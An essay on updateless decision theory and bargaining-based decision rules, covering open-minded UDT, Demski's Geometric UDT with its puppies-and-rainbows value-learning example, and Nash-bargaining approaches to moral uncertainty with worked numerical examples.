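An agent that follows UDT uses the same prior for every decision. This seems sensible in counterfactual mugging, where the coin is fair and the prior treats it as fair. But a real agent has to use the beliefs it starts with, which may leave out important possibilities or take silly ones seriously. UDT gives the agent no way to correct such mistakes later, because it can respond to what it observes only in the way that looked best under its original prior.

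### Possibilities the agent overlooked

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of something it had missed. They worry that competing AI systems might commit to a hard line before thinking things through, because whoever commits to one first often wins.

The example is a version of Chicken. A driver is heading towards an opponent who can predict her perfectly. He moves first, either swerving or driving straight, and she sees what he does before she chooses. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If she would swerve on seeing him drive straight, he will predict this and drive straight. If she would drive straight whatever he did, he will swerve. An updateless driver therefore adopts the policy of always driving straight.

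But some opponents are crazy and drive on no matter what they predict. If the chance of meeting one is c, always driving on has an expected utility of −10c and being ready to swerve has an expected utility of −1, so she should be ready to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Now suppose she had never considered crazy opponents. She adopts the policy of always driving on, and thinks of the possibility only when she sees her opponent coming straight at her. A closed-minded driver would stick to her plan, but an open-mindedly updateless one asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that corrected prior. If her answer is one in five, always driving on would have been worth −2, so she swerves. She doesn't treat her opponent's behaviour as evidence that he is crazy, so if her corrected prior were only one in twenty,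 she would keep driving, whereas an updateful driver would swerve whatever the prior.

Her open-mindedness can be exploited. A sane opponent who foresees her change of mind can drive on deliberately, so that she thinks of crazy opponents and swerves, getting −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always follow the best policy under the corrected prior and also be immune to this trick. They prefer to accept this vulnerability, which is reasonable here because, under the one-in-five prior, she loses 1 by swerving and an average of 2 by refusing to reconsider.

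They don't settle where the corrected prior should come from. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities unchanged when a new possibility is added. Critics reply that discovering the new possibility may be evidence about the old ones.

### Possibilities the agent takes too seriously

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) discusses a problem with broad priors. An agent needs to start with a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, but such a prior also includes many nonsensical hypotheses.

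Suppose an agent's prior gave it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward any visitor whose policy is updateful everywhere. The agent ends up on Earth, with overwhelming evidence that it is there, and Omega asks it for $100. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an agent following UDT will refuse, because refusing is part of the policy that looked best under its prior. The usual claim that a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

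A commenter objected that updateful agents have the same trouble. An agent that starts out convinced that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples might never eat one. Demski answered that such an agent can at least lower the god's probability as it sees evidence, whereas UDT uses only the original probability. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding updateful behaviour might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how certain it was that UDT would go wrong, but he doubted that the rewards and punishments would all cancel out.

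His other example is a counterfactual mugging that Omega repeats every week, using the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 a week, but it landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100 a week forever. If money has constant value, an agent following UDT keeps paying, because a deal worth taking once is worth taking every time. Demski expects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week. Several commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that the repetition amounts to a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example persuades only those who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World is the better argument.

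An orthodox defender of UDT, imagined in Demski's post, argues that an agent must trust its own prior because it has nothing more accurate to use. Demski responds by asking what prior we should give a powerful AI. Suppose we have narrowed our prior to two candidates and can't tell which describes our beliefs, but the AI will be able to. If the AI commits to an even mixture of the two, the result may be catastrophic according to our real beliefs. We would want it to find out which candidate is correct and use it. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the AI, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

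The interlocutor also argues that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose to remain one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. These results concern the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, so they don't show that an agent with a poor prior would be right to keep using it.

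### From branches to bargainers

Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor both suggested to Demski that the possible branches of an agent's future might bargain with one another. Demski illustrated the idea with the repeated mugging. Suppose Omega comes only five times, you start with $500, and you maximise the product of your final wealth in the two branches.

| Times you pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
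|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then stop. This matches the intuition that a few payments are reasonable and endless payments are not, but it assumes that the fallback is no money in either branch. If the fallback is instead to refuse Omega and keep the $500, paying even once leaves the tails branch worse off, which a fair bargain would rule out. Demski admits that bargaining is hard to apply here because the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch. He left a proper version as an open problem and solved it, at least provisionally, a year later with an example about an AI that has to learn what people value.

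### Puppies and rainbows

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) supposes that we are about to switch on a superintelligent machine and have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, which we think are equally likely. In rainbow-world people value rainbows, and in puppy-world they value puppies. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will have seen enough of us to know which world it is in. It can then fill the universe with rainbows or puppies.

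In the local version of the example, people care only about their own world. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 in rainbow-world and nothing in puppy-world. A universe of puppies is worth 90 in puppy-world, since puppies are harder to make, and nothing in rainbow-world. In the non-local version, people care just as much about what the machine would have made in the other world. People who value rainbows get 100 for rainbows in rainbow-world and another 100 for rainbows in puppy-world. The table gives the expected utility of each of the machine's four policies under even odds.

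| Policy | Local values | Non-local values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

With local values, UDT chooses the policy we would want, which is to look at people and give them what they value. The machine never updates its prior, but this policy scores 95 and the best alternative scores only 50. With non-local values, always making rainbows scores 100 and looking at people first scores 95, so the machine will make rainbows even though it will see beyond doubt that people love puppies.

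Demski calls non-local hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor. He argues that a utility function can be non-local even if it scores puppy-world using only the facts of puppy-world, because one world can contain facts about another. Puppy-world may contain a fact about what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. If not, somebody in puppy-world might simulate rainbow-world in detail. Mathematics would also be enough, since it contains a description of each world, or a good approximation to one. The effect can also arise indirectly, if a powerful being in puppy-world creates or destroys puppies according to what it thinks would have happened in rainbow-world.

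We could avoid the problem by giving non-local hypotheses a probability of zero. Demski is reluctant to do this because human values may be non-local. Someone who thinks torture is wrong may well hope that it doesn't happen even in a world where everyone has come to approve of it.

### The rule

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. Let H₁ to Hₙ be the hypotheses into which the prior divides, u the utility function and π_b the fallback policy. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest

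∏ᵢ ( E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, π_b] ).

Each factor is the expected gain over the fallback if Hᵢ is true. Demski sets π_b to whatever an updateful agent would do, which could be maximising expected utility after each observation or Thompson sampling with the updated probabilities. In both cases a hypothesis has more influence over the fallback as evidence makes it more probable.

He also offers a weighted version, in which each gain has the hypothesis's prior probability as its exponent:

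∏ᵢ ( E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, π_b] )^P(Hᵢ).

The weights make the answer less sensitive to how finely one divides the prior into hypotheses. Demski says that he chose Nash's solution mostly out of habit and that other bargaining solutions might work equally well.

The fallback guarantees that people can expect at least as much as they would have had from an updateful machine, whichever hypothesis is true. The bargain can improve on the updateful result, which may be inefficient because an updateful agent considers only the world it is in. It therefore passes up trades that give up what matters less under each hypothesis in return for what matters more.

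### Why Demski's examples leave nothing to trade

With local values, the updateful policy already gives each hypothesis its maximum value, 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. Neither can gain, so the machine follows the fallback.

The non-local version leaves no room for a bargain either. Suppose that the machine fills a fraction r of rainbow-world and a fraction s of puppy-world with rainbows, and the rest of both with puppies. The hypotheses then score

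rainbows: 100(r + s), puppies: 90(2 − r − s).

Both scores depend only on the total r + s. Increasing this total raises the rainbow hypothesis's score and lowers the puppy hypothesis's score. The fallback has r = 1 and s = 0, which gives 100 and 90. Any policy that leaves neither hypothesis worse off than the fallback must therefore also have r + s = 1, which gives the same scores.

Geometric UDT therefore avoids making rainbows everywhere, but because it forbids losses, not because of the product of gains. The rule is also indifferent between making what people value in each world and making the opposite in each world. To get a machine that gives puppies to people who love them, we have to add that it should stay with the fallback unless it can do better.

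### A case with room for trade

Bargaining helps when the hypotheses put different weights on the two worlds. Suppose filling rainbow-world with rainbows is worth 1,000 under the rainbow hypothesis, and filling puppy-world with them is worth 3,000. Under the puppy hypothesis, puppies are worth 300 in rainbow-world and 100 in puppy-world. Each hypothesis thus puts three times as much weight on the other's world as on its own.

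| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Expected utility at even odds | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value in each world | 1,000 | 100 | 550 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | not allowed |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 400 | 200 | not allowed |
| Make the opposite in each world | 3,000 | 300 | 1,650 | 400,000 |

An updateful machine chooses the policy in the top row, which gives each hypothesis control over the world it cares about less. UDT with even odds always makes rainbows and leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Geometric UDT has the two hypotheses trade control of the worlds, so each gets three times as much as it would from the updateful machine.

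No mixture of policies does better. If the machine gives a small fraction ε of rainbow-world back to rainbows, the product of gains becomes (2,000 + 1,000ε)(200 − 300ε), which is about 400,000 − 400,000ε. If it instead gives a fraction ε of puppy-world back to puppies, the product is (2,000 − 3,000ε)(200 + 100ε), which is also about 400,000 − 400,000ε.

The result looks perverse to people who love puppies, because the machine learns this about them and then covers their universe with rainbows. It can tell them that it would have made puppies in the other world, where they would most like to have them. This is a good answer only if they really care about a world that doesn't exist. If the machine has mistaken a passing sentiment about other worlds for a serious preference, they have lost everything they cared about and gained nothing.

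### The fair prior

At even odds, always making rainbows scores 2,000 and the exchange of worlds scores only 1,650, but the exchange is the best policy under a different prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, to distinguish it from the honest prior, which is how likely the agent actually thinks each hypothesis is.

We can calculate a fair prior from the gains. As in Nash's proof, if we rescale each hypothesis's gains so that the chosen policy gives it 1, that policy also has the largest sum of rescaled gains. It therefore maximises a weighted sum of the original gains in which hypothesis i has weight 1/gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gain under the chosen policy. Dividing these weights by their total gives the probabilities in the fair prior. In the weighted version of the rule, the weights before this division are P(Hᵢ)/gᵢ, where P(Hᵢ) is the honest probability of hypothesis i.

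With gains of 2,000 for the rainbow hypothesis and 200 for the puppy hypothesis, the weights are 1/2,000 and 1/200, a ratio of one to ten. The fair prior therefore gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 1/11 and the puppy hypothesis 10/11. Under this prior, the expected utility is about 545 for exchanging worlds, 364 for always making rainbows or always making puppies, and 182 for the updateful policy.

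Other priors would justify the same choice. The machine will make puppies in rainbow-world if their probability q satisfies 300q > 1,000(1 − q), and rainbows in puppy-world if 3,000(1 − q) > 100q. Any q between 10/13 and 30/31 meets both conditions, but only 10/11 makes the two hypotheses' weighted gains equal.

The fair prior can change when nobody has learned anything about human values, so it isn't a forecast. If we measured the puppy hypothesis's utility in units a tenth of the size, its gain would be 2,000 and the fair prior would be even odds, although the machine would do the same things. If we kept the original units but rainbows in puppy-world were worth 2,000 to the rainbow hypothesis instead of 3,000, the gains would be 1,000 and 200, and the probability of puppies would drop to 5/6. In the comments on his post, Demski says that under UDT probabilities feel more like a "caring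 measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch. This describes the fair prior well, so a machine that used it to bet on which world it was in would lose money.

### Is the rule compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms?

Garrabrant openly rejects the independence axiom, but Demski says his own proposal satisfies the axioms, and he calls the connection between the two proposals "a bit weak". He argues that the chosen policy is Pareto optimal, so by the complete class theorems of statistics it maximises expected utility under some prior. An observer who saw the machine exchange worlds could describe it as an ordinary UDT agent whose prior made puppies ten times as likely as rainbows.

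This is correct about the policy, but the ranking that produced it violates independence. In the same example, one compromise has the machine fill all of puppy-world and half of rainbow-world with rainbows, for gains of 2,500 and 50. Another has it fill all of rainbow-world and half of puppy-world with puppies, for gains of 500 and 250. Both products are 125,000. A fair coin toss between the compromises gives expected gains of 1,500 and 150, with a product of 225,000, so the rule prefers the toss to either compromise, as Ann and Ben did.

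Demski's agent uses the product once, at the start, to choose a policy for everything it will ever face, whereas Garrabrant's couple go on ranking new lotteries by it. After choosing, the agent can forget the product and maximise expected utility under the fair prior, so a trader who arrives later has no inconsistency to exploit. (If two policies tie under the fair prior, the agent must also remember which one it chose.) The couple could also fix their weights after their first bargain, and would satisfy independence from then on. Demski's agent would need a new bargain, with new weights, if it discovered a decision that its original policy hadn't covered.

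### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Demski points out a serious defect in his rule. It appears when the last example includes two more hypotheses, neither concerning puppies or rainbows. One says that people want the machine to paint the moon red, and the other that they want the moon left alone, exactly as strongly. Any policy that raises the value under one of these hypotheses lowers it under the other, so every permitted policy gives both a gain of zero, which makes the product zero. Exchanging worlds would still triple the value under the rainbow and puppy hypotheses without lowering it under the other two, but the rule is indifferent between the exchange and the fallback.

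The weighted version has the same problem, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A pair of hypotheses would be enough to spoil the bargain even if we put the odds against them at a billion to one.

One fix is to drop from the product any hypothesis that can't gain under any permitted policy, while still protecting it from losses. This restores the exchange of worlds, but it works less well for hypotheses that are almost opposed. If each of the moon hypotheses could gain a tiny amount, they would stay in the product, and with equal weights the machine would give up nearly half of the large gains on rainbows and puppies to double the tiny ones. Weighting by probability helps if the moon hypotheses are improbable.

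No such repair is available when a trading hypothesis has an exact opposite among the other hypotheses. Suppose that in each world, rainbows are exactly as bad under one hypothesis as they are good under the rainbow hypothesis. Any gain under the rainbow hypothesis is then a loss under its opposite, so the rule forbids the exchange. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, the rule permits no improvement on the fallback at all. Demski expects this to be common because machine learning methods use very broad sets of possible utility functions. He suggests requiring only that the policy be efficient for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values. Hypotheses outside the coalition would then lose the protection that motivated the rule, and if human values were among them, the machine could ignore us just as UDT might have.

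### Two losses make a positive number

A commenter noticed that if a policy leaves two hypotheses below the fallback, both factors are negative and their product is positive. In Demski's own local example, the fallback is the updateful policy, which gives the hypotheses 100 and 90. Its gains are zero, so its product is zero. Making the opposite in each world, which means rainbows for people who love puppies and puppies for people who love rainbows, gives both hypotheses nothing. The gains are then −100 and −90, which multiply to 9,000, so a machine that followed the formula literally would choose this policy.

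Nash's rule avoids this by discarding every option that leaves a party below its fallback. Demski clearly intends the same restriction, since he says that bargaining can only increase expected utility under each hypothesis. But the restriction has to be part of the rule, because anyone who programmed the formula as written would get the opposite of what he wants.

In the weighted version, a less probable hypothesis always has less influence over the choice, because doubling a hypothesis's gain multiplies the score by 2^P(Hᵢ), whether the gain was a thousandth or a thousand. The same commenter mistakenly worried that improbable hypotheses would count for more when the gains are less than 1, because a small exponent brings a fraction closer to 1.

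### Should the machine just make rainbows?

The strongest objection in the comments on *Geometric UDT* is that UDT gets the non-local example right. If people care equally about both worlds, whatever their values, it doesn't matter which world we are in, so there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they are cheaper.

Demski replies that the even odds might describe our values, if we care equally about rainbows and puppies, and in that case he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. Or they might describe our uncertainty about values that we already have but can't yet state. If those values turn out to favour puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided. The commenter answers that the distinction seems to disappear if both hypotheses are non-local. Demski accepts that the expected utility argument for having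 the machine learn our values assumes that those values are at least partly local. He says his own argument is closer to the claim that we know Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are.

That claim is too strong. In the non-local example, always making rainbows is worth 200 if our true values favour rainbows, and Geometric UDT gives us only 100. In the example with room for trade, the figures are 4,000 and 3,000. Whatever our true values are, Geometric UDT does at least as well by them as an *updateful* machine. It does better than UDT only if UDT would have ignored those values, and it does worse if UDT would have favoured them.

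A better reason for the insurance is that UDT's choice depends on how we scale the utilities. UDT makes rainbows because 100 is more than 90, but those numbers come from different utility functions, and comparing them requires a common unit. If we had scaled the puppy hypothesis's utilities up by a fifth, a universe of puppies would be worth 108 and UDT would always make puppies. The commenter's remark that rainbows take fewer resources to make assumes that a universe of rainbows matters as much to people who love rainbows as a universe of puppies does to people who love puppies. We may have no grounds for this assumption when we don't know what we value. Geometric UDT gives the same answer whichever units we choose, so whether the machine ignores us doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This reason doesn't apply to someone who is confident of the common unit and content to maximise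 the expected total, and for them the commenter is right.

Others in the discussion thought that the example misdescribes what we want from such a machine. One said that people want it to follow a good process for working out what to do, and aren't uncertain about some fixed right answer. A machine that followed this process wouldn't settle the matter in advance by expected utility. Another proposed a simple fix, which was to tell the machine to match the pattern of values it finds in the world where it is, rather than maximise that pattern everywhere. The values would then be local, and UDT would learn them without any bargaining.

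This fix is attractive because it is simple and because the machine would never cover the universe with something its inhabitants don't want. But it ignores any real concern people have for other worlds, and the gains from trade that such concern makes possible. How much we lose depends on how strong that concern is, and Demski's argument shows only that we can't be sure it is absent.

### Demski's later writing

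Demski has not replaced the rule. *Geometric UDT* is the most recent of the three posts listed in his wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026. The entry describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski has also sketched a more general approach, though he says he has not fully worked it out. In this approach, the agent groups possible worlds by what it might turn out to care about, and bargains only between the resulting groups. If there is only one group, the agent follows ordinary UDT. If every fact about the world is also a fact about what the agent cares about, it behaves updatefully.

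In Geometric UDT, the right answer to counterfactual mugging depends on how the agent groups possibilities into hypotheses. Suppose an agent cares only about money in the world it is in, and treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. Its fallback is to refuse Omega, which leaves both hypotheses with nothing. Paying would give the heads hypothesis $10,000 but leave the tails hypothesis $100 below its fallback, which Geometric UDT doesn't allow. An agent that puts heads and tails in one hypothesis maximises a single expected gain, which is $4,950 if it pays, so it pays.

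## What fixes the fallback, the weights and the list of parties?

Demski's agent has to decide whether heads and tails are one party or two. Nash didn't face this problem with Bill and Jack, because they were two people who could each keep their own goods if the barter failed. When the parties are hypotheses, possible selves or parts of one agent, Nash's formula can't be applied until somebody decides who the parties are, how much each one counts, and what happens if they don't agree.

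### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have examined these choices most closely for moral uncertainty, where someone doesn't know which moral theory is true. The most popular proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each act by every theory and averaging the scores, weighted by how likely each theory is. This requires a common unit for theories that may have little in common. A simpler rule is to follow the theory you find most probable, but dividing that theory into two versions can then change what you should do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, try to avoid both problems by making the theories parties to a Nash bargain. Each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, meaning how probable she thinks it is.

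If there are only two acts, each favoured by one theory, and the fallback gives each theory its worst available result, the rule chooses each act with a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it, as Thompson sampling does. The result changes when a good compromise is available. If each theory values its own favourite act at 1, the other theory's favourite at 0 and a third act at 0.7, the rule chooses the third act for certain whenever both credences are between 0.3 and 0.7.

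In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, James has a fixed sum to give away and doesn't know whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. Many people in his position want to split the money. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, barring an exact tie, whereas under the bargaining rule he can split the money in proportion to his credences. But the bargaining rule ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole sum to the winner equally with that split, because it averages over chance within each theory before multiplying across theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin, and they count this against the rule.

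### Choosing a fallback

When two people fail to agree, the fallback is whatever they then do, which an observer can find out. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact about them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the fallback as something to choose for the good results it gives. Their candidates include the worst available result for each theory, letting a theory drawn at random decide, and doing nothing.

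Using the worst available result as the fallback causes trouble if someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Abdullah awards grants and can't decide whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans do. The table gives the value of four applications under each view.

| Application | All sentient animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
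| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two views equally likely. Without the rat experiment, the worst results are 10 and 0, so eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9. Their product is 45, and no other grant or mixture does as well. With the rat experiment, the worst results are −50 and 0. The cash grant now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project 65 × 9 = 585, so adding an application that Abdullah was always going to reject means he should switch to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst result only among Pareto optimal options, which solves this problem.

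Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a fallback based on property. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. If the representatives reach no agreement, each spends its share as its theory recommends. This preserves James's wish to split his money, because the split is the fallback. Neither representative can gain without the other losing, so James has no reason to choose the coin toss instead.

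Their main example of a successful deal concerns Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or malaria nets. If they receive fractions f, c and m of her money, the theories' scores are

utilitarian: 10f − 10c + 3m, anti-natalist: −10f + 10c + 3m.

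With equal credences, if each theory spent its half on its favourite, the effects would cancel out and both theories would get 0. Under the bargain, everything goes into nets, which gives each theory 3.

The fallbacks mentioned so far all give the same answer in that case, but only because the theories are evenly matched. Suppose Jane's credence in utilitarianism is 3/4. We can use her credences as exponents in the product and compare the results.

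| Fallback | Utilitarian score | Anti-natalist score | Money for fertility | Money for nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane gives nothing | 0 | 0 | 7% | 93% |
| Each theory gets its worst result | −10 | −10 | 29% | 71% |
| Each theory spends its own share | 5 | −5 | 53% | 47% |
| A theory drawn at random decides | 5 | −5 | 53% | 47% |
| Jane acts on current expected value | 10 | −10 | 100% | 0% |

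The third and fourth rows agree because the scores are proportional to the money. They could differ for causes that don't cancel each other out, such as James's. If each of his causes had diminishing returns, half the money would do more than half the good, and spending separate shares would be a better fallback for both theories than drawing lots.

The last row shows updateful choice, Demski's fallback in Geometric UDT, for an agent who isn't about to learn anything. On her current credences, Jane's expected value is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 for fertility and 3 for nets. The fallback is therefore fertility, which the utilitarian theory already ranks highest, so there is nothing to bargain about.

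It also brings back the problem of units. If we multiply the anti-natalist scores by four, the expected value of fertility falls to −2.5 and that of nets rises to 5.25, so the fallback puts all the money into nets. Demski's machine avoided this because it learned which values were correct within three seconds, and an updateful agent that is certain of its values doesn't need to compare scores across different sets of values. When the evidence is incomplete, the fallback's choice depends on how the scores are scaled. Thompson sampling, which *Geometric UDT* offers as another version of the updateful fallback, doesn't have this problem, since it only requires knowing which act is best under each hypothesis. This is a good reason to prefer it, although it makes the fallback a lottery.

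Kaczmarek and colleagues also use a lottery when resources can't be divided. In their example, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. You can save all of one group and lose the other, or leave the shafts alone and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. On one theory the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Drawing lots between the theories' favourites would give them 15 and 7.5 on average, while leaving the shafts alone gives them 18 and 9, so both accept that. (Kaczmarek and colleagues print 16 and 8, which leads to the same conclusion.)

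But if someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it, no deal is possible, so she falls back on the lottery and pushes him with a probability of one tenth. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three offer a variant in which she does whatever the lottery makes most likely. In a choice between two acts, she would then follow the more probable side, however much is at stake for the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same fault in the rule of following one's favourite theory.

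The fallback also determines how far the bargain resists fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that multiplying one theory's values by any positive number doesn't change the outcome, so an improbable theory can't dominate merely because it describes enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it can still dominate because of where the fallback is set. Heiyau is 99 per cent sure that insects don't suffer. Her ordinary projects are worth 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, and helping insects is worth the reverse. If the fallback is worth 0 on both theories, she should help insects with a probability of 1 per cent. But if the fallback is doing nothing, and this is worth −200 on the probable theory and 0 on the improbable one, she should help insects for certain. The probable theory then gains between 200 and 201 from any agreement, a difference that hardly affects the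 product, whereas the improbable theory's gain ranges from 0 to 1. The result is the same whenever the probable theory's fallback is below −99.

### Threats

A weak fallback is a weak bargaining position, so each party has a reason to make the other's fallback worse. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn $10 by working together or $2 each by working apart, and can divide the money however they like. With money valued linearly, Nash's solution splits the gain equally. If their fallbacks are a and b, Ann receives

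a + ½(10 − a − b) = 5 + ½(a − b).

With fallbacks of $2 each, Ann and Ben get $5 each. But Ann's share depends on the difference between the fallbacks, so she gains from any threat that would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. If she can commit to wrecking his workshop if the talks fail, which would leave her with nothing and Ben $8 in debt, the formula gives her $9 and Ben $1. Ben accepts because $1 is better than a debt of $8, even though he would have had $2 with no deal and no threat.

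*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by Diffractor, describes the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, a solution for games in which the players can pay one another. Each player chooses a fallback strategy, and the players then maximise their total payoff and divide the surplus equally. Each player therefore chooses the fallback that will give them the most in the final division, which may be a strategy they would have no other reason to follow.

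Inside a single agent, the designer can rule threats out. Demski's fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do, so the hypotheses don't choose it. Each of Jane's theories has to use its share as that theory recommends. But Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe each representative as free to use its share as it likes, which would give it a reason to make threats. The marketplace, like real markets, therefore needs a rule against extortion as well as a rule about ownership.

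### Copies of a party

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a budget between their two causes, with equal weights and fallbacks of zero. If Ben's cause gets a share x, the product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2. Now list Ben's claim twice, so that two parties benefit from the same share. The product becomes

x × x × (1 − x),

which is largest when 2/x = 1/(1 − x), so x = 2/3. If the second claimant is a real person, giving the cause more money may be fair. If it is the same hypothesis written down twice, the cause has gained a sixth of the budget from a clerical error.

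Dividing the original weight between the copies solves this. Ben's weight of 1/2 becomes two weights of 1/4, and

x^(1/4) × x^(1/4) × (1 − x)^(1/2) = x^(1/2) × (1 − x)^(1/2),

so the share returns to 1/2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. They conclude that their rule is robust to how one individuates moral theories, an advantage over following the most probable theory.

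Kaczmarek and colleagues give up this advantage by using Nash's unweighted product, so credences determine only what each theory owns. Jane, whose credence in utilitarianism is 3/4, then puts 45 per cent of her money into fertility instead of 53. If we divide utilitarianism into two identical versions, each owning half of its money, the fallback stays the same but the fertility share rises to 51 per cent. They call the choice between the weighted and unweighted products unimportant for their purposes, but it matters to anyone who isn't sure how many versions of utilitarianism to count. Using credences to set both the fallback and the weights, as Demski's weighted rule also does, counts them twice. This looks inelegant but protects against copying.

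Adjusting the weights doesn't help when the new parties want different things. For example, the budget is $100 and Ben's cause is rescuing animals. A dollar saves three dogs or one cat, and Ben cares only about the total number. With half the budget, he saves 150 dogs. If a party for dogs and a party for cats replace him, each with half his weight, Ann still gets $50, but the other $50 is divided equally and saves 75 dogs and 25 cats. No positive weight for the cat party will restore the original result.

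If D dogs and C cats are saved, a single party with weight w contributes (D + C)^w to the product, so extra dogs can make up for having no cats. If that party is split equally into a dog party and a cat party, they contribute D^(w/2) × C^(w/2), which is zero without cats however many dogs are saved. Dividing the gaming party in Garrabrant's five-world example had the same kind of effect, even though the total weight on games didn't change. If the fallback already spends something on cats, the cat party can also veto any deal that leaves it with less, however small its weight.

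Clone independence therefore covers only exact copies. Two versions of utilitarianism that disagree about animals aren't copies, so the answer can depend on whether we enter them as two parties or as one party with an average view. In Ben's case, the formula can't determine whether cats and dogs are interchangeable or each group has its own claim, but we could ask him which he thinks.

### Which decisions belong to the bargain?

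The bargain's result depends on whether a person takes her decisions together or separately. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on helping local homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, the choice about money matters far more than the choice about killing, and under common-sense morality the reverse is true. The theories' scores are as follows, with the utilitarian score first.

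| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The theories disagree about each decision. If Jenny treats the decisions separately, with the worst results as the fallback, she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each concedes the one that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

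Bargaining over everything together is clearly better here, but nobody can bargain at once over every choice she will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Any smaller grouping seems arbitrary to them, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether the two issues are taken together or separately, if the theories agree that they are separable. This was one reason they tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of that rule. In the version published in 2024, they called bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

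Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she should. This is sensible advice for Jenny, but it makes the right act depend on how much someone can plan. Two people with the same values and evidence could have different obligations because one has a better memory. The problem is most extreme for an updateless agent, which chooses a policy for every observation it might ever make.

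### Rival solutions

Choosing a different bargaining solution doesn't remove the need for these inputs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received, so exact copies make no difference, even without weights. If Ben's claim is listed twice, Ann and both copies could each have received the whole budget, and an even split between Ann and Ben still gives all three parties half of that maximum. But if Ann faces separate parties for dogs and cats, each party gets a third of the money, and the animals' share rises from one half to two thirds. Weighted Nash bargaining would have kept it at one half. When the parties are hypotheses, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs some way to account for their probabilities.

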